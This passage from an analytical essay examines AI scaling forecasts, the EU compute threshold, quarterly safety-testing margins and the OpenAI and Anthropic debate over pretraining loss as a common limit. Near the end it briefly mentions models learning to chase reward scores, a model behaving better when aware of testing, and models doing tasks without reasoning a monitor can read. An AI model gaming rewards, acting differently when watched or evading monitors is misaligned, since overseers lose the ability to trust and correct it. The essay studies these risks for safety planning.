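Caputo argues that this ties the law to pretraining just as progress starts to come from other sources. He cites reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and researchers who blamed a shortage of good training data, though he notes that others disagreed. Reasoning models offered another way to improve capability. His criticism holds even if pretraining still works, because gains from other sources make training compute a poorer guide to capability. A limit based on pretraining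 loss would have the same weakness.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it, and must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo grants that these provisions help, but expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an authority with scarce resources a clear cutoff. He also thinks regulators would have to stretch the law's phrase about cumulative training compute quite far to cover reasoning models. This criticism seems too strong. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this compute includes what is used to enhance a model before deployment, including through fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. This can cover the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, but not the compute they use later to answer questions.

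Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a developer can match a model that once required 10²⁵ FLOP with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption would not apply to the new model, even though its capabilities were the same.

### How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model set dates

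AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts when AI research will be automated. One of the forecasting methods behind it uses the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The forecasters estimated the time horizon an AI would need to match the best human engineers at the coding involved in AI research, and then when the trend would reach it.

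A horizon that is now *H* hours and doubles every *d* months will reach the required *R* hours in *d* × log₂(*R*/*H*) months. With made-up values of *H* = 8, *R* = 1,024 and *d* = 6, it must double seven times, which takes 42 months.

The forecasters also considered a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The same seven doublings would then take about 31 months, and infinitely many would take only 60 months. They argued that the doublings have to get shorter at some point, because an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't determine when the doublings start to shorten, and the forecast dates depend heavily on that choice.

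The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group released in December 2025, makes the horizon depend on effective compute rather than the date. The forecaster projects compute and research labour, uses them to calculate how fast effective compute grows, and finds the date when there is enough of it to automate coding. Automation then adds to research labour, which speeds up the next advance.

How strong that feedback becomes depends on how much harder each discovery is than the last. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses a simple equation from growth economics to explore this:

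growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*A* is software efficiency, *I* is the research input, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional research helps, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, the research input is *c* × *A*, and the growth rate becomes *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement raises the growth rate, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. If *λ* is smaller, the growth rate gradually falls.

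Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be above or below 1. Their median estimates for other areas of software, where data are scarcer, were above 1, but not significantly. The equation may overestimate speed because it ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. It may also underestimate speed because the stock of chips will probably grow.

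AI progress may already be ahead of the dates in AI 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that a doubling of progress at Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But comparing dates tests only the scenario's timing, which could be right or wrong independently of its mechanism.

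### When one kind of claim fails

Three imaginary developments show how differently these plans and forecasts can fail.

| Plan or forecast | Compute growth slows, with the same returns | AI research effort doubles the pace of progress | People find a cheap method that produces a large, general jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's continuity assumption | Holds, with more time to prepare | Holds, with less time to prepare | Fails |
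| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Less likely to be reached | Reached, if further acceleration seems likely | Not reached, because AI did not cause the gain |
| EU compute presumption | Still works | Misses more models as algorithms improve | Misses capable models trained with less compute |
| Time horizon extrapolated by calendar | Dates too early | Dates too late, unless the forecast includes the feedback | Dates too late |
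| Time horizon extrapolated by effective compute | Dates can be corrected with a new compute forecast | Dates right if the feedback is right | Dates too late |

The cheap new method would still leave Anthropic with some warning, because the company's policy has separate thresholds for particular dangers such as biological weapons. The European Commission could also designate the new models if it noticed them.

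If AI progress becomes twice as fast, DeepMind's plan works only if safety research speeds up as well. DeepMind's researchers expect AI to accelerate safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they find the longer term hard to predict. For example, a safety team that needs 12 months to prepare for each new generation of models can keep up if generations arrive 12 months apart. If they start arriving every 6 months and the team works only one and a half times as fast, it needs 8 months per generation and falls another 2 months behind with each one, even though capability never jumps relative to inputs.

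## Turning an informal trend claim into a testable one

Nobody can check "scaling is steady" against data as it stands, because the phrase doesn't mention a quantity or a result that would count against it. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether scaling was steady. Hirschman traces disputes over stylised facts to the step from everyday words to measurements, which for a trend claim involves seven choices:

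1. The variable and its unit. "Capability" could mean a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public capability index, or a time horizon in hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in 2024 at 90 per cent on the ECI but 40 per cent in time horizon.
2. Which models count. This could be every release, only those that set a record, or one company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results for the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes all developers.
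3. The period. Someone who starts the ECI series in 2022 sees an acceleration, while someone who starts in mid-2024 may see a fast but steady trend.
4. The form of the curve. Epoch AI wrote "constant rate" as a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, and compared it with seven other curves. The fastest of these was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.
5. The tolerated deviation, which is how far progress can depart from the curve before the safety plan suffers.
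6. The rival claim, which has to predict something different about the same data. "Progress comes in jumps" is no rival to a straight line through yearly averages if both would produce the same averages.
7. The result that would refute the claim, allowing for measurement error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be noise.

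The word "jump" also needs a measurable definition. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in the history of technology in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and jumps of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

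A ten-year threshold is far too high for AI, where a jump equal to six months of progress could disrupt a safety plan. The investigators' rule for consecutive jumps matters more here. After two in a row, they usually treated the faster pace as a new trend and measured later progress against it. This is sensible for forecasting, but it can mean that recurring jumps no longer count as jumps, so anyone testing whether jumps recur should keep the original baseline.

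### Two versions of each claim

With these choices made, "scaling is steady" could become either of the following claims. The numbers are only examples.

- Steady pace: The best ECI score among public models rises in a straight line, and its slope in 2027–2028 is between 0.8 and 1.25 times its slope in 2025–2026. The rival claim is that the pace has at least doubled. The steady claim fails if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope ratio lies entirely outside the tolerated range.
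- Steady returns: If a developer keeps its training method the same, a curve fitted to its smaller models predicts the pretraining loss of a model with ten times the compute to within 2 per cent. The rival claim is that returns change abruptly at larger scales. The steady claim fails if at least two of the first five predictions miss by more than 2 per cent.

"Jumps recur" could become one of these:

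- Jumps in the index: In 2027–2028, at least two models beat the previous best ECI score by six months' more progress than the time since that record would explain, at the average pace of 2025–2026. The rival claim predicts no such models. The jump claim fails if there are none, and a single one leaves the question open.
- Jumps in particular abilities: Of 20 hacking tasks chosen before 2027, at least three go from under 20 per cent success to over 80 per cent between one model and its successor, which used less than four times the training compute. The rival claim predicts at most one. The jump claim fails if there are none or one, and two are inconclusive.

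All four could be true at once, because a few jumps in the index might not change its average slope much. A safety team therefore has to work out which version its plan depends on.

### A model of quarterly testing

Suppose a developer tests its best model every quarter and raises an alarm if the score is within 5 points of a level it considers dangerous. Capability grows 15 points a year on average. If growth is perfectly steady, the score rises by 15 / 4 = 3.75 points between tests. This is less than the 5-point margin, so a test always triggers the alarm before the score reaches the dangerous level.

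Now suppose that steady growth contributes only 11 points a year and the rest comes from jumps at random times, one a year on average. Jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 points, so larger jumps are less likely, and the chance that a jump exceeds *x* points is e^(−*x*/4). Average growth is still 11 + 4 = 15 points a year.

Steady growth now contributes 11 / 4 = 2.75 points a quarter, so total growth exceeds the 5-point margin if a quarter's jumps add up to more than 2.25 points.

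There are 0.25 jumps per quarter on average. If they occur independently, the chance of exactly *n* jumps in a quarter is e^(−0.25) × 0.25^*n* / *n*!, the Poisson formula. One jump exceeds 2.25 points with probability e^(−2.25/4) = e^(−0.5625), or 57 per cent. Two jumps together exceed 2.25 points with probability (1 + 0.5625) × e^(−0.5625), or 89 per cent.

| Jumps in the quarter | Chance of that number | Chance that they total more than 2.25 points | Both |
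|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.47% | 56.98% | 11.09% |
| 2 | 2.43% | 89.03% | 2.17% |
| 3 or more | 0.22% | about 98% | 0.21% |

The last column adds up to 13.47 per cent, so growth exceeds the margin in about 13 per cent of quarters. The chance that growth stays within the margin for four quarters in a row is (1 − 0.1347)⁴, or 56 per cent, so growth exceeds the margin at least once in about 44 per cent of years.

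A large gain does no harm if the dangerous level is still far away, so the chance of an undetected danger each year is below 44 per cent. When a quarter's growth exceeds 5 points, it does so by about 4.5 points on average. Averaged over all quarters, this excess is 0.1347 × 4.5 = 0.61 points, out of mean growth of 3.75. A dangerous level that falls within the excess gets no warning, so the chance of reaching a given distant level without an alarm is about 0.61 / 3.75, or 16 per cent, compared with zero under steady growth.

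The numbers are invented but fairly close to what people have observed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that the company's score rose about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months.

### Testing more often or widening the margin

The next table gives the chance that growth exceeds the margin at least once in a year when jumps occur.

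| Time between tests | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 7.5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 months | 44% | 28% | 17% |
| 6 months | 100% | 46% | 30% |

If growth is steady, the developer can make up for less frequent tests with a wider margin. Six-monthly tests need a margin of at least 7.5 points, and quarterly tests need at least 3.75. If progress comes in jumps, more frequent testing helps much less. Even continuous testing would leave a 25 per cent chance each year of a single jump larger than 5 points, so a developer who fears large jumps needs a wider margin.

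In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its test interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests, after completing one round three days late. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the policy's safety buffer, a sixfold scale-up. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, so the longer interval relied on a trend claim. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

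Other companies tie tests to inputs or results as well as to the calendar. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the Korean company Naver aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. A later version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. A compute trigger brings tests forward if inputs grow faster, but it doesn't protect against a jump in capability from the same inputs.

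### Which details matter

The developer can find out which details matter by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes. Steady growth of up to 20 points a year, or 5 a quarter, would still fit within the quarterly margin, so a forecast that is off by 2 or 3 points would not change the conclusion. Another acceleration of 90 per cent would raise growth from 15 to 28.5 points a year, or 7.1 a quarter, which would exceed the margin even without jumps.

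The distribution of jump sizes also matters, even when the average is the same. If every jump were exactly 4 points, a single jump would always exceed the margin, and this would happen in 63 per cent of years instead of 44.

The first jump claim above would be a poor test for this developer. It covers only jumps worth at least six months of progress, or 7.5 points. In the model, about 74 per cent of two-year periods contain no jump that large. The developer could conclude that jumps do not recur and keep a testing schedule that regularly fails because of smaller jumps. It would do better to test directly whether the score ever rises by more than 5 points in a quarter.

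### Adequate for one purpose

The claim "capability grows 15 points a year" is not exactly true if part of the growth comes in jumps. It is still accurate enough to conclude that capability will rise by at least 50 points in five years, because steady growth alone contributes 55. But it is not accurate enough to conclude that quarterly tests with a 5-point margin are safe, because a jump between tests could exceed that margin.

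In *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that researchers should test hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, instead of confirming or falsifying the model itself. In *Model Evaluation*, she also distinguishes such adequacy from how accurately a model represents its subject. On her view, a safety team should test whether AI progress is steady enough for the team's schedule, which is easier to settle than whether progress is steady in general.

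Judging whether data are good enough for a purpose is harder when one group produces the data and another uses them. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) makes this objection with an example from microbiome research, and it seems just as relevant to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. An outside safety team can read the conclusion but can't fully check whether the evidence is good enough for the team's purpose.

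### Why the response should come before the result

Analysts who know the result can choose the method that gives the answer they want, often without noticing. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny. A threshold of 2 falls within that range, so those choices could decide whether the claim passes. Epoch AI reduced this freedom by deciding in advance to rank its curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months.

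Borderline results cause trouble even when everyone accepts the measurements. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In early November Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it, while Anthropic still said in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A rule for estimates close to 2 would have made this dispute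 much less important.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels, and allows for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small. If a model sets off an alert and Google decides the model is still far from the dangerous level, Google may respond by changing the alert threshold. This may be right when the original threshold was too cautious, but a company that wanted to avoid acting on an alert would do the same, so Google should specify beforehand what evidence would justify the change.

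The main objection is that fixed responses can be unreasonable when circumstances change. Anthropic had promised to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The objection is stronger against promises to stop than against fixed responses in general, since a promise to run more tests is far less burdensome and easier to keep.

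The developer in the example could adopt three rules. If the confidence interval for a quarter's gain lies below 5 points, it keeps its schedule. If the interval lies above 5, it widens the margin to 10 points and restricts the model until further tests show it is below the dangerous level. If the interval includes 5, it applies the wider margin at once and repeats the tests within a month. With uncertainty as large as that in Gemini 3 Pro's score, the developer may often have to use the third rule, so it should make sure it has the resources for the extra tests.

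## Testing steady scaling with data on compute and pretraining loss

Compute is the easiest part of "scaling is steady" to test, because it is a physical quantity that someone has to buy. But many leading developers no longer disclose how much they use to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

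The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the parameters used. Marin, an open research project, used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The formula implies that the model was trained on about a trillion tokens.

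Both methods multiply several uncertain numbers, so the errors multiply too. Suppose an outsider knows only that the run in the first example used 15,000 to 30,000 chips at 30 to 50 per cent of their top speed for 60 to 120 days. The estimate ranges from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of almost seven. That range includes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's estimates, warns that the estimates for recent and undisclosed models may be revised.

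The errors can also be mostly in one direction. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. These models include some that advanced the frontier of capability.

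Such errors matter less for a long trend than for a recent change. If the latest estimate is three times too high, apparent growth of fivefold a year over six years is really about 4.2-fold a year. In a comparison between this year and last, the same error could make 1.7-fold growth look fivefold.

### The growth of frontier training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This means compute doubles every 4.6 to 6 months. On a logarithmic scale, the ends of the interval are 0.86 and 1.11 times as steep as the central estimate, so the whole interval would fall within the tolerance of a safety plan that assumed fivefold growth and allowed slopes from 0.8 to 1.25 times as steep. The interval would be less reassuring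 for a plan that depended on total growth over five years, which is 1,024-fold at the low end and 7,776-fold at the high end.

The longer record shows no obvious break. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for a broader set of models that includes early image recognition. This is a little slower, but the difference may be due as much to the choice of models as to the period.

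The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. Either the trend has slowed or a developer has kept such a run secret, and public data can't yet show which.

Growth in training compute may also slow because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and overtake a run that began earlier. On current trends, runs reach that length around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in training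 compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

### The supply of chips

Growth in the supply of chips looks steady if the data start in 2024, but not if they start in 2023. *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The formula from the first section, log 2 / log *g*, converts these rates into doubling times.

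| Quantity | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, many kinds of model | since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2023 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
| Capacity to run agents, all chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

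On a logarithmic scale, chip sales since 2024 have grown about half as steeply as in 2023, an unusual year in which companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Steady growth therefore doesn't fit the data if 2023 is included, but it may fit the data from 2024 onward. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The lack of a significant slowdown is weak support for a constant rate, because the data since 2024 cover less than three years.

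The figure for agents is consistent with the slower growth of chip sales. It covers all the chips sold so far, whereas the 2.5-fold figure covers only new sales. This difference explains only a little of the gap. If quarterly sales grew at the rates in the table, the raw computing power of all chips sold would have risen about 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026. The rest of the gap comes mainly from newer chips, which run models much faster than you would expect from their operations per second. This is partly because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so faster memory helps even if the chip's operations per second stay the same. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

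A safety team concerned with how many AI agents could work at once should watch the stock of capacity to run them. For the size of the next training run, the flow of new chips is a better guide to how long the present trend can last. The annual growth factor for compute in a frontier run is twice that for the supply of new chips. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, so the share of the supply that a run occupies has to grow by roughly another 1.4 each year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's total because most AI chips still belong to others. Once the top companies hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total production. Production would then have to accelerate for scaling to continue at its present pace, and spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

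### Why training compute now explains less

Training compute was a good summary of a model when nearly all of its compute went into one pretraining run. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at each problem, which the 6 × *N* × *D* formula doesn't count when applied to the pretraining data. Reasoning models use further compute on every question, so two users of the same model can get different capabilities depending on how long they let it work.

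Developers also use large amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Total compute matters, but the size of the final run has become a poor measure of it, which weakens the EU's compute threshold. We may also learn little about the most capable models from fivefold growth in the largest runs, because those models are not necessarily the ones with the most training compute.

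### How loss falls as compute grows

Unlike compute, which is an input, pretraining loss measures a result. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each token that comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, also known as log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69.

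A scaling law describes how this loss falls as training compute *C* grows, for a fixed training method:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is a floor that the loss cannot fall below, however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and *α* depend on the method and the data. Suppose the floor is 0.4, the loss at 10²² FLOP is 0.8 and *α* is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess over the floor by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71. The loss falls to 0.68 at 10²³ FLOP, 0.60 at 10²⁴ and 0.54 at 10²⁵. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. So if compute grew at a steady rate and the scaling law held exactly, a chart of loss against time would flatten.

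Researchers can test such a law by publishing a prediction before the training run. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the Marin team did this for the model described above. The team predicted a loss of 2.252, and the model achieved a lower loss. A prediction published in advance is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, though this one covers a single run of modest size.

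Results from the company Magic fit steady scaling less well. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports losses on unseen maths problems of 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte of text at about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A power law without a floor, fitted to the first three points, predicts 0.554 for the fourth. The actual loss was 6 per cent higher, three times the tolerance suggested in the previous section for "steady returns". A floor might explain the difference, but it could not have been estimated from the first three points because the improvement had not yet begun to shrink.

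### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Even a perfect scaling law would not make abilities rise smoothly. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in 12 per cent of attempts. With 95 per cent accuracy per step it succeeds in 36 per cent, and with 99 per cent accuracy in 82 per cent. Between 90 and 99 per cent accuracy, the average loss on those steps falls only from 0.105 to 0.010. Pretraining loss also averages over every token, most of which are easy, so a large improvement on the few tokens that decide whether an argument is valid may hardly change it.

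To predict abilities from loss, a forecaster would need to know in advance which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published that scale on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. He therefore thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He released the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* like this test because the code has never been public,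 so a model can't do well by having memorised it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026. From GPT-4o to the unreleased model, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 40 to 48 per cent.

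On this measure, OpenAI's pretraining did not improve steadily. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that the larger GPT-4.5 was only a brief exception. Part of this pattern might be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss per token. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, while the blog's author doubts it. The 2024 change in tokens would not explain a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed them again for later models.

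gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. If so, the steep fall should end once the backlog is used up. Much depends on this. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, the recent pace would bring OpenAI to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old pace, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68.

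### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table gives some of the values for both companies, as reported by 机器之心, and their scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
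| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses are not comparable between companies, because each company used its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models' losses on the same passage each add up to 200. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes of text, as Magic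 does, makes the losses comparable if the companies also agree on the text.

Whether Anthropic's curve is clearly steeper in 2026, as 机器之心 describes it, depends on which models one counts. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell at almost the same rate, 0.022 a year, up to Fable 5.2 in November. If the November internal model is the endpoint instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because it starts from a release date, which may come months after training, and ends with a model that is still unreleased. METR avoided a similar problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

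Proportional changes are a little safer to compare, since a constant difference in token length cancels out. From mid-2024 to November 2026, the loss of released models on each company's own tests fell by about 16 per cent at OpenAI and 15 per cent at Anthropic. OpenAI made most of its progress in 2026.

### Loss as a common limit

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning to become less reliable as loss falls, so one possible milestone is a successor to it.

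Kaplan accepts much of the case for this measure. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and they can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 22 points apart. A limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the ECI. METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this hypothesis as less thoroughly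 reviewed than METR's usual research.

The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or train with a different objective, and still have an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so they would not notice. To lower its score on practical benchmarks, the developer would have to make its product worse or lie. In a discussion below his post, Davidmanheim argues that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although he agrees that deliberately sabotaging this one would be trivial. An agreement could require outside auditors to inspect the training method, but it would then lose some of the simplicity that makes a single number attractive.

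Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. The automated audit's score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

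Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the pretrained model while keeping the later training similar, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds more reinforcement learning to a small model. Stronger pretraining has its own risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, and thinks limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous.

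The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also measuring models' capabilities after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, and a pause of some days before a company uses a new model in its own capabilities research. Anthropic had already announced in late November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

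Algorithmic progress could continue while either company's limits were in force. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's own concern that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would therefore limit compute instead. A cap on all the compute a company uses would also slow the experiments that produce new algorithms, which a limit on the loss of finished models does not restrict.

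## How capability scales are built and how they can distort a trend

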